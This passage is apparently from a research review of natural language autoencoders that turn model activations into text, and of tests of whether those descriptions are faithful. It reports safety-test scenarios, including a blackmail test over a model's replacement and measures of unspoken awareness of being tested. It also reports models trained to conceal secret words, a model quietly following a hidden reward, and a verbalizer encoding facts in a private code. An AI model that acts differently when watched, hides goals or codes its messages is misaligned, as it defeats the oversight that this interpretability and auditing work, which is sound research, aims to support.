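Better reconstruction can't supply a detail that is missing from the activation. A faithful description would omit it, but the warm start trains the verbalizer to write specific sentences with examples. A passage in *Understanding Confabulation* gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but the description is right that someone's real name has just appeared, and "Ellzell" ends like "Grizzell". The activation may have held the kind of fact and some of the spelling, which the verbalizer expanded into full names. A judge comparing the names with the text would mark all three as errors, even if they partly reflect what the activation held.

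The activation may also contain the detail while the verbalizer gets it wrong. This happened in Dingeto's marketplace stories, where a classifier could recover some details far more often than the verbalizer stated them correctly. In such cases, a better verbalizer could produce truer claims, and a score that rewarded the right details would help.

Finally, the description may be faithful to an activation that doesn't match the text. Bazzani and Mossing created such cases by adding a signal for an unrelated concept to the model's internal state while it processed ordinary web pages. They then checked whether the descriptions mentioned the concept. A description that did so would be true of the activation but false of the page. The verbalizers got better at mentioning the added concept for most of their training, which suggests that reconstruction can improve faithfulness to the activation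 even when comparing the description with the text wouldn't show it.

The same researchers also found that the two kinds of truth can conflict. When they briefly rewarded descriptions for claims that a judge could verify against the text and its likely continuations, the claims became substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became less likely to mention the added concepts. Training a verbalizer to match the text may therefore teach it to ignore the activation when it differs from the text, which is when an auditor most needs the description.

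To separate the three causes, researchers could train classifiers to predict attributes with a few possible values, such as a writer's occupation, from activations. Suppose a teacher's letter is described as a nurse's. If the classifier outputs "teacher", the verbalizer has misreported the activation. If it outputs "nurse", the description is faithful and the target model has encoded the wrong occupation. If it finds no occupation, the verbalizer has probably guessed, though the classifier may have missed something. The researchers could check this by adding a signal for "nurse" to activations from other teachers' letters. The verbalizer's answer should change if it depends on the occupation encoded in the activation, but not if it is a guess based on the letter's general subject.

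Researchers could then repeat the measurements at several points in training. If claims matched the activation more often as the FVE rose, while their agreement with the text stayed flat, reconstruction would be making the descriptions more faithful in a way that existing counts don't measure. If agreement with the activation also stayed flat, the FVE would be rising for some reason other than truer claims.

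## Whether a description that recovers a state explains what the state does

A description can be true of an activation and still omit or misstate what the model does with it. Researchers normally test a claim about a state's role with an *intervention*, in which they change the state and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld's benchmark is an intervention that Lindsey and colleagues carried out on Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025.

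Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph showed a feature associated with Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But it might have gone straight from Dallas to Austin, with the Texas feature as a by-product. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had been a by-product, the answer should have stayed "Austin".

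The features in this experiment belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute that researchers train to imitate Haiku because the model's own components are hard to read. Two mechanisms can produce the same outputs in different ways, so good imitation doesn't prove that the substitute works as Haiku does. Šekrst and Geld still accept the result because Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the substitute misrepresented Haiku's calculation, the changes it predicted would tend not to happen. The bigger drawback is that each graph takes a great deal of human work and covers only one prompt.

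### Steering with an edited description

A natural language autoencoder makes some interventions much cheaper, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into an edited activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of the carrot couplet, which changed the rhyme about half the time. They also replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and they scaled the difference between the original and edited reconstructions before adding it to Opus 4.6's own activation:

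new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Here h is the original activation, Δ is the difference between the two reconstructions, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

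The researchers also tried a stricter version, replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description. Opus 4.6 still produced "rabbit", so this version doesn't confirm that the model relied on the original activation. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several words, or that the reconstruction was too imperfect. On Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The evidence for a plan at the line break is therefore better for Haiku than for Opus.

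Adding a "mouse" signal might make a model more likely to write about mice whether or not it plans its rhymes. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it, and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the formula's last character and steered the model with the average difference this made. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector.

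Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a hidden belief about the situation, which the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs as easily as a belief.

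The data support the weaker reading, since all of these would respond to the steering the same way. But they rule out the idea that steering only promotes words from the edit, because the edit named no number. The setting is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

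### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety testers want to know whether a model detects that it is being tested, because it may behave better if it does. In one test, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and, in one transcript, wrote nothing about a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

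Because nobody can observe the model's belief directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found suspicion of a test in any of them. Since one flagged description is enough, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts.

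In the first comparison, between ordinary use and tests, the measure flagged two ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model's output never expressed any suspicion. The researchers take this as a sign of unspoken awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state registering only an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would produce the same difference.

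Some of the published examples support the weaker reading. One description counted as showing awareness mentions "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" (MMLU is a well-known set of multiple-choice questions). A model could recognise that style in a student's homework without thinking that anyone was testing it. The remark about a constructed scenario is much closer to a suspicion, so the measure probably counts both recognition of a question style and suspicion of a test. It can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged, and even descriptions taken right beside a stated suspicion didn't express it.

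In the second manipulation, the researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt. Adding this difference at every layer raised the measure on all six tests, and subtracting it lowered the measure. They interpreted this to mean that the descriptions tracked the model's suspicion. But the verbalizer takes its input from one of the layers they altered, so it may have just reported the idea of testing that they had added. The description would then be faithful to the activation but wouldn't show what the unaltered model believed.

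Subtracting the difference also reduced the suspicion expressed in the model's output on three alignment tests. This is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes about tests, rather than only detecting their format. But it doesn't show that the same state is a belief when the output expresses no suspicion.

Finally, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. This is the weakest of the three results, because the rewriting removed the typical features of a benchmark along with the reasons for suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion,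 not that it shows how strong the suspicion is.

To separate the model's belief that it is being tested from the format of the prompt, researchers could vary the two independently. They could give the model benchmark-style questions with convincing evidence that a student needs help with them, and casual messages with convincing evidence of a test. The state is more than a format detector if the descriptions follow the evidence, but only a format detector if they follow the layout.

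### Labels for single neurons

Researchers met the same difficulty in an earlier project that gave English labels to single neurons. A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activity on each word is a single number. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in the 2019 model GPT-2 XL, working from text on which each neuron was active. A language model then used only the label to predict the neuron's activity on each word of other text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

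Bills and colleagues' method goes from a neuron's activity to a label and back. According to Šekrst and Geld, Bills and colleagues pointed out that the score can't show whether a label captures what the neuron does or something correlated with it.

Only about 0.6% of the labels scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring labels on new sentences. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text that the neurons responded to. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

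The high scores came partly from the choice of examples. Bills and colleagues scored each label on five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages will expose the mistake is only 0.5%. Among the 300 labels, the original score was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the new test (−0.1). This is weak evidence about labels in general, because all 300 had original scores in a narrow range at the top.

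Huang and colleagues then asked whether the model used these neurons for what their labels described. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as completing "The capital of Canada is", and replaced the values of some neurons with their values from a different prompt. If the model used those neurons to represent the country, the answer should have changed to the capital of the country in the other prompt. Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as badly as choosing them at random, except on tasks with numbers, where it worked slightly better. Choosing neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words worked far better.

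So the labels often failed to describe even when a neuron was active, and they were almost useless for predicting its effects. This was partly because a model usually spreads a concept over many neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

### From neurons to features

Later work moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are usually easier to interpret, and found more efficient ways to score the labels. But a label can still describe when a feature is active without describing what the feature does. In 2024, EleutherAI found a feature in a Pythia model that was active on various prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The feature made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. A label that listed the prepositions would have been true, but it would not have indicated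 this effect. EleutherAI concluded that labels for such features need causal tests.

EleutherAI's ideal is to run a model on activity predicted from labels, which would also take account of effects. The group tried this with one layer of Gemma 2 9B and a sparse autoencoder of about 131,000 features, around 50 of which were active at any time. Llama 3.1 8B read each feature's label and a short text, then classified the feature as active or inactive at the last word. It correctly identified 42% of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones. The 10% error rate on inactive features means that about 13,000 were wrongly classified as active, compared with the 50 or so that were actually active.

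In preliminary trials, replacing the encoder with predictions from labels almost completely destroyed the model's performance. Gemma could still produce fairly coherent text when the researchers removed the false alarms and supplied the true strength of each feature that Llama had found. But Llama's own estimates of these strengths had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values.

This is a stricter test than comparing two lists of numbers, because errors count more when they affect what the model does. The labels may not account for all of the errors, however. With the same labels, Llama found 42% of the active features without a quality score for each label and 58% with one.

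### Scores from a network that has learned nothing

If a score shows that researchers have found something a model learned, it should be much lower for a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on randomised versions, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested whether the labels helped Llama recognise words on which a feature was active.

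In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially with the larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The label scores fell to roughly chance only in a separate control, where the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

A random network can do this well because it still receives the same input vector every time a given word appears. A feature that responds to the word "stop" may therefore exist without any training, and the label "active on the word 'stop'" will be true. In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues accept that the labels may faithfully describe the simple processing that a random network does.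 Their result shows that a good average score is poor evidence of more complicated processing.

The same control would work for natural language autoencoders. The verbalizer and the reconstructor would still need to start as copies of a trained model, since a randomly initialized network can't write English, but the activations they describe and reconstruct could come from a randomly initialized network. If the reconstruction score stayed high and the descriptions still mentioned plans or suspicions, those claims could not come from anything the target network had learned.

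### Do descriptions help to predict behaviour?

Someone who knows why a model did something should be able to say what would have made it act differently. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to natural language autoencoders and two other tools. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Anthropic's original system.

They first built a program called CHIVE, in which Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B's explanation of a function called "randomNum(max, min)" gave the range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, although the code gives numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

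The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. A language model then estimated the probability of each claim from the transcript, either alone or with help from one of the tools. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

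| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the descriptions made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Allowing more queries or having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions didn't change it.

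The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The predictor received a description that explicitly stated the cause for only three of the 479 true claims. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

Only some of the descriptions helped, and others were misleading. In one case, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set when they stream on Twitch, without naming anyone, and Gemma looked up the goals of a streamer called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of examples of famous streamers, which was reasonable because xqc is one. The predictor therefore concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. The descriptions had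 plausibly identified the subject of Gemma's state but left out where the name came from.

This is the most direct evidence so far that descriptions can mention the right things and still not explain behaviour, but it has limits. The autoencoders described Gemma and Qwen3-8B, and descriptions of smaller models tend to contain more errors than those of Opus 4.6. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kind of tool helped in the audit of the misaligned model because the descriptions revealed an idea that appeared nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can read it.

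The researchers also questioned whether the descriptions had been needed to find the causes in Anthropic's best-known cases, including the Russian replies and the ignored calculation tool. They gave two older Claude models only a summary of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the claim that the descriptions revealed causes nobody would have thought of. But the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the summaries, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An investigator with several plausible guesses also still needs to know which one to pursue.

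### Steps the model doesn't write down

A verbalizer would be especially valuable if it could reveal reasoning that a model does not write out. To look for such reasoning, researchers gave about 900 competition mathematics problems to Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to answer without writing any working first, and the researchers examined the description of the last activation before each answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether the descriptions contained a method, intermediate values and a coherent route to the answer.

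A few descriptions looked impressive. For a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's description contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. More often, the descriptions contained fragments of reasoning mixed with irrelevant numbers and methods. They were worst at explaining errors, and gave a reasonably clear account of the mistake for only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers.

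Even the good descriptions may contain steps that Gemma didn't take. A verbalizer that recovered the problem and the answer from the activation could work out the steps itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes descriptions that draw on the verbalizer's own processing from those that draw on the target's, and a correct formula could come from either. For a problem about the diagonals of an octagon, the description gave the general formula and the right answer, 20, but Gemma could have retrieved that answer from memory without using the formula.

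The researchers tried to settle one case by steering. When asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description suggested that Gemma was looking for the smallest Carmichael number (a special kind of composite number), which is 561. When the researchers edited the description to state the real task and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

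This result supports the description less strongly than it first appears to. The researchers did the same for 65 problems whose descriptions seemed to contain a mistake they could correct. Steering with the matching edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from a different problem corrected 10. In some cases, almost any disturbance seems to have been enough to move Gemma to the right answer. The rhyme result is less open to this objection, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce a mention of a mouse.

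### A test of claims about roles

To test whether a description explains what a state does, researchers need cases where two accounts agree about the state but disagree about its role. For the question about Dallas, one account could be that the model holds "Texas" and uses it to find the capital, and the other that it holds "Texas" but finds the capital another way. Researchers could replace the relevant activations with those from the same question about Oakland. The model should then answer "Sacramento" if the first account is right and "Austin" if the second is. Because the new activations come from a real prompt, the result wouldn't depend on the reconstructor.

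With several hundred such cases, including many in which the state turned out to be a by-product, three groups of predictors could forecast the results. The first group would get only the prompt, the second would also get the description with every claim about roles deleted, and the third would get the prompt and the full description. If they were right 60%, 65% and 80% of the time, the claims about roles would account for 15 of the 20 points gained. If the second and third groups both scored 65%, the descriptions would help only by identifying the state.

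The cases would have to come from models that haven't been altered for the test. Matched pairs would be easier to create by retraining only a model's later layers, but the verbalizer would then write the same descriptions for both copies, as in the earlier example of the model that stops softening bad news.

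## Which further checks close the gap

Forecasting experiments of this kind would measure how well descriptions explain a model, but they wouldn't improve the descriptions. Several researchers think the round trip can be repaired. They accept that a good reconstruction doesn't prove a description faithful, but they attribute the problem to the particular score, reader or model, all of which researchers can change. Even Šekrst and Geld would keep natural language autoencoders, but add a stage after the description in which auditors test a sample of its claims by changing the model's internal state.

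### What each check catches

The table compares seven checks. "Partly" means a check exposes only some cases, or works only when researchers already know which claims are true.

| Check | Hidden encoding | Copying | Guesswork | False details | Wrong account of processing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Partly | No | No | No | No | One rewrite per description |
| Independent reader | Yes | No | No | No | No | Training another reader |
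| Input-only baseline | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Training a reader on the text alone |
| One-claim rivals | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Writing the rivals and finding out which account is true |
| Claim flips | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | One careful edit per claim |
| Intervention | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, if the claim predicts an effect | Many runs of the model per claim |
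| Planted facts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only for roles that researchers plant | Altering a model for each fact |

Rewording a description removes codes in its phrasing but not codes in its choice of false claims. The same edit, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright", can serve as a rival or a flip. With a rival, researchers know which account is true and check whether the reader ranks it first. With a flip, they measure how far the score falls, which shows whether the reconstruction depends on the original claim. If that claim is false and changing it still lowers the score, the word may be part of a code.

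An input-only baseline measures the reconstruction score a reader can get from the source text without a description. Dingeto gave the reader of a released system the text and got a score of 0.27, compared with 0.84 for the descriptions. The low score doesn't show that copying is unimportant, because the reader had trained on descriptions and had never learned to use raw text. Bazzani and Mossing tested a version of their system whose verbalizer received activations from 12 positions at once. Its FVE was about 0.8, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reader trained specifically on the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, so copying a dozen tokens could account for about four-fifths of the system's score. Although the two studies used different models and measures, a reader that has learned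 to use the text provides a fairer baseline.

Intervention is the most direct way to test an account of processing, but it takes a lot of effort. Šekrst and Geld therefore suggest first editing the claim about a state's role to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor marks the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would leave some true and important claims unverified, because the reader may ignore them.

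Šekrst and Geld would also report claims that identify a state separately from claims about what the state does. They would treat the error rate for claims that people can check as the minimum to expect for claims that people can't. About three-quarters of the specific details in the descriptions of Opus 4.6 were wrong, so an auditor would start by presuming that most specific claims about its processing are wrong too. They acknowledge that the two rates may not be similar, but the rule at least keeps auditors from trusting a description just because it is fluent.

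### A score that depends only on the average

Other researchers want to change what training rewards. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek and colleagues prove that the usual reconstruction score has a blind spot even when the reader is perfect. The system scales every activation h to length 1, and the reader's guess u also has length 1, so the squared error is

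‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h · u)

The product h · u is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A description usually fits many activations. If μ is the average of those activations, the average error is 2 − 2(μ · u), which is lowest when u points the same way as μ:

lowest possible average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

In this result, the best score depends only on the average of the activations that a description leaves possible. Two descriptions whose averages have the same length therefore get the same best score, even if one rules out far more activations than the other.

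Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The four directions average to zero, so the lowest possible average error is 2. For example, a reader that guesses "right" has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 in the four cases. Now suppose the reader gets the true description "horizontal". This rules out up and down, but guessing "right" still gives an average error of 2, because the error is either 0 or 4.

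The description "right or up" would also halve the possibilities. But those two directions don't cancel out, so it would cut the lowest possible error to 0.59. Training would therefore favour "right or up" over "horizontal", although both are equally informative.

Similar cases could arise with text. A description saying that a writer feels strongly about a new law is useful, but it would score zero if the activations for strong support and strong opposition pointed in opposite directions. Exact cancellation is presumably rare in real activations, which consist of thousands of numbers. The example shows that the blind spot exists but doesn't show how much it matters in practice.

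### Removing noise instead of guessing

To reward this kind of information, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA. Its reader gets the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. The copy is

noisy copy = a × h + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

In their example, the true direction is right, b is 0.6 times a, and the noisy copy points about halfway between right and up. Without a description, the reader's best estimate is a compromise between right and up, with a squared error of 0.44. If the description is "horizontal", the reader can exclude up and the error falls to about 0.01, so the description is now rewarded for what it rules out.

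The amount of noise matters. If the copy is almost clean, the reader doesn't need the description, and if the copy is pure noise, the test is the same as ordinary reconstruction. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

reward = −½ × ∫ (average squared error in estimating the noise) dλ

Here λ is the logarithm of a² ÷ b², and it ranges from −8 (nearly all noise) to 8 (nearly all signal). With this weighting, the reward approximates how much the description helps the reader predict the activation. In the example with four directions, the reward for "horizontal" is about ln 2 higher than for an uninformative description, which is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

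Lek and colleagues trained ordinary systems and Flow-NLA on three models and scored both with the same judges. The first figure in each pair is for the ordinary system:

| Model described | Claims the passage supports | Writing defects per description | Accuracy on questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% → 28% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 80% → 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22% → 39% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84% → 84% |
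| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 19% → 27% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 78% → 78% |

The descriptions became more accurate and better written without becoming less useful for questions about the text. For two of the three models, they became slightly worse at revealing whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of their claims were still unsupported. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so Flow-NLA mainly stopped reconstruction training from making the claims worse.

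It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the new reward. Flow-NLA scored descriptions with a running average of the reader's recent versions, while the ordinary systems used the latest version. A steadier reader might reduce bad habits under any reward. Training an ordinary system with the same averaging would test this.

The new reward also can't prevent relabelling, because each relabelled description still fits the same activations. Lek and colleagues accept that their method may still reward unsupported wording and that it doesn't guarantee a true account of the model's processing.

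### Rewarding a choice between rivals

The reader in an ordinary system never has to choose between two accounts of the same activation. Denamganaï proposes to add this choice to training, with a reward for ranking true accounts above false ones. In the standard version of such a game, the penalty is

penalty = max(0, margin − score of the true account + highest score of any rival)

With a margin of 0.10, the penalty is 0.09 if the true account scores 0.80 and the best rival scores 0.79. It disappears only when the true account leads by at least 0.10. A description that mentioned only "a legal question" would give "trademark" and "copyright" about the same score, so the penalty would favor a more specific one.

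Nobody has yet trained a natural language autoencoder this way. Denamganaï suggests starting from the released system, which already ranks true accounts slightly above their rivals, and comparing different orders and amounts of training. The reader's output may hold more information than the reconstruction score captures. In one of his tests, a small classifier trained on that output distinguished original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.53 for the usual reconstruction score. But he defines cosmetic changes as ones that preserve meaning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the verbalizer's style. He hasn't tested the classifier on fluent rivals that make a false claim.

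A bigger obstacle is finding true accounts to train on, since the verbalizer's own descriptions are often false. A judge with the transcript can correctly label claims about the text. But training on rival accounts drawn from the transcript might make descriptions less likely to mention concepts added to the activations, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that matched the text.

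Verbalizers can also raise such rewards without improving. Dingeto rewarded one for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but a separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

A line-up can work without a co-trained reader. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) compare candidate concepts with the activation directly. They first use an existing method to read likely single words from an activation, such as "black". The model completes these words into candidate concepts, such as "black hole". They then place each candidate in a fixed prompt about remembering a concept, record how the model represents it a few words later, and rank the candidates by how well these representations match the original activation.

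Gong and colleagues tested this method, Concept Lens, on 2,400 sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it. Averaged over five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten for 37% or 55% of the sentences, depending on which method supplied the single words. When they added the right concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time for every model, which means many of the failures occurred because the model had not generated it as a candidate. Replacing one concept's representation with another's also shifted the model's answers in the expected direction.

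Concept Lens doesn't train a describer and a reader together, so there is no pair that could develop a private code. But it ranks short concepts, not statements. It might rank "trademark law" above "copyright law", but it can't compare two accounts of what the model does with either concept.

### Training the model to be readable

If an activation doesn't hold a fact in a readable form, a better reward for the verbalizer may not help. Dingeto therefore changes the model under study. The method is called RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It attaches simple classifiers to one layer of the model during training, and each classifier tries to predict a chosen fact from the activation. The model trains to minimise

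total loss = error in predicting the next word + w × error of the classifiers

The number w sets how much readability counts toward the total. To lower that total, the model has to store the chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. It matters that the correct answers come from outside the model, because when Dingeto instead trained activations to resemble their own reconstructions, facts that had been readable disappeared. The model could improve the match by dropping whatever the reconstruction left out.

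RECAP worked almost perfectly on the toy stories with five details. It increased the model's average surprise at the next word by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Dingeto tested readability with newly trained classifiers, in case the original ones had adapted to the model. The new classifiers recovered the chosen details every time in all five runs. In the story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the describer had used "market" and "mirror" as a code. For the RECAP version of the model, a new describer correctly wrote "forest" and "compass", and swapping either word lowered the reconstruction score by about 0.33. The new description still included a made-up ending, but the reader didn't use it. No private codes appeared in any of the RECAP runs.

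The results were mixed on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep a readable record of whether each had appeared recently. Given one passage with a word and one without it, new classifiers gave the higher score to the passage containing the word 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for a version without RECAP. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 1% more equally likely words, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, equivalent to about 15% to 22% more words.

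The descriptions improved much less than the activations. About 45% of the words the describer claimed were in the text were actually there, up from 6%. The reconstruction still depended on many false words. When a classifier found the same share of the chosen words as the describer, about 80% of the words it reported were correct. A larger reader, a direct reward for true claims and several other changes didn't close this gap. So on Pythia, RECAP mainly gives auditors a classifier to check descriptions against.

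That check also held up when Dingeto tried to defeat it. In each description, an automated adversary replaced a true word with the false one that lowered the reconstruction score least. This lowered the score about 87% less than a random false word would have. The classifier for the RECAP model still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while the one for the ordinary model did no better than chance.

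The main limitation is that someone has to choose the content in advance. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen 64. An auditor could include "trademark" in the list, but nobody can train a classifier on a motive nobody has thought of, and auditors most want descriptions to reveal unexpected motives. For the content auditors did choose, the classifier is already more accurate than the description.

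RECAP also has to be maintained during further training. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the classifiers, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, though applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it. And the model may not use the information it has learned to store in readable form. In one test, changing the activation barely affected the model's behaviour.

### Secret words with known answers

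Researchers can also plant a fact in a model and check whether the descriptions reveal it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 altered versions of each of four models, each version trained to conceal a secret word such as "moon" or "salt". They gave an altered model and its original the same neutral prompts, subtracted the original's activation from the altered model's, and had a verbalizer describe the difference.

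This design rules out some explanations that have weakened other results. The prompts never mentioned the secret word, so the verbalizer couldn't copy it. And unlike in the audit of the misaligned model, the verbalizer came from the original model, which had never learned the secret.

The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the altered models. The best results came from positions before the user's message, where the activation is the same whatever the user writes. To find out whether the verbalizers favoured certain words regardless of the model, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the descriptions of each altered model mentioned the other models' secrets. Most secret words appeared much more often for the right model, but "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared often for all of them.

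The researchers further trained the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer on differences from six altered models and on word analogies, with a bonus for naming the right word, then tested it on seven altered models whose secret words were not used in training. The share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%. The same training raised the share for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

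These results are strong for the systems tested, but they may not carry over to an ordinary model. An auditor may have no unaltered original to subtract. Even if the original is available, the difference may contain the effects of long training on many subjects rather than one secret. The Qwen2.5-7B system became unusable on a version of the model that had been heavily trained further on code. A secret word is also a single, concrete idea, and a researcher who knows it can search the descriptions for it.

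Broader changes were harder to identify. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested three models trained to give bad advice, for example about risky investments. An auditing agent tried to work out what each model had learned. Its reports, graded from 1 to 5, averaged 2.67 with the autoencoder's descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 1.80 when the agent could only question the models. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes mentioned the subject, but they opened with remarks about genre and format, which the agent mistook for the main finding.

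Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a production model has no planted secret, so nobody can confirm that a method which finds planted secrets also finds real ones. Researchers can still make the planted cases more realistic. Denamganaï suggests adding a signal to a model's internal state without changing the transcript, or giving the model an instruction and removing it from the transcript the auditor reads. In either case, researchers would need another method to confirm that the model's state had changed as intended.

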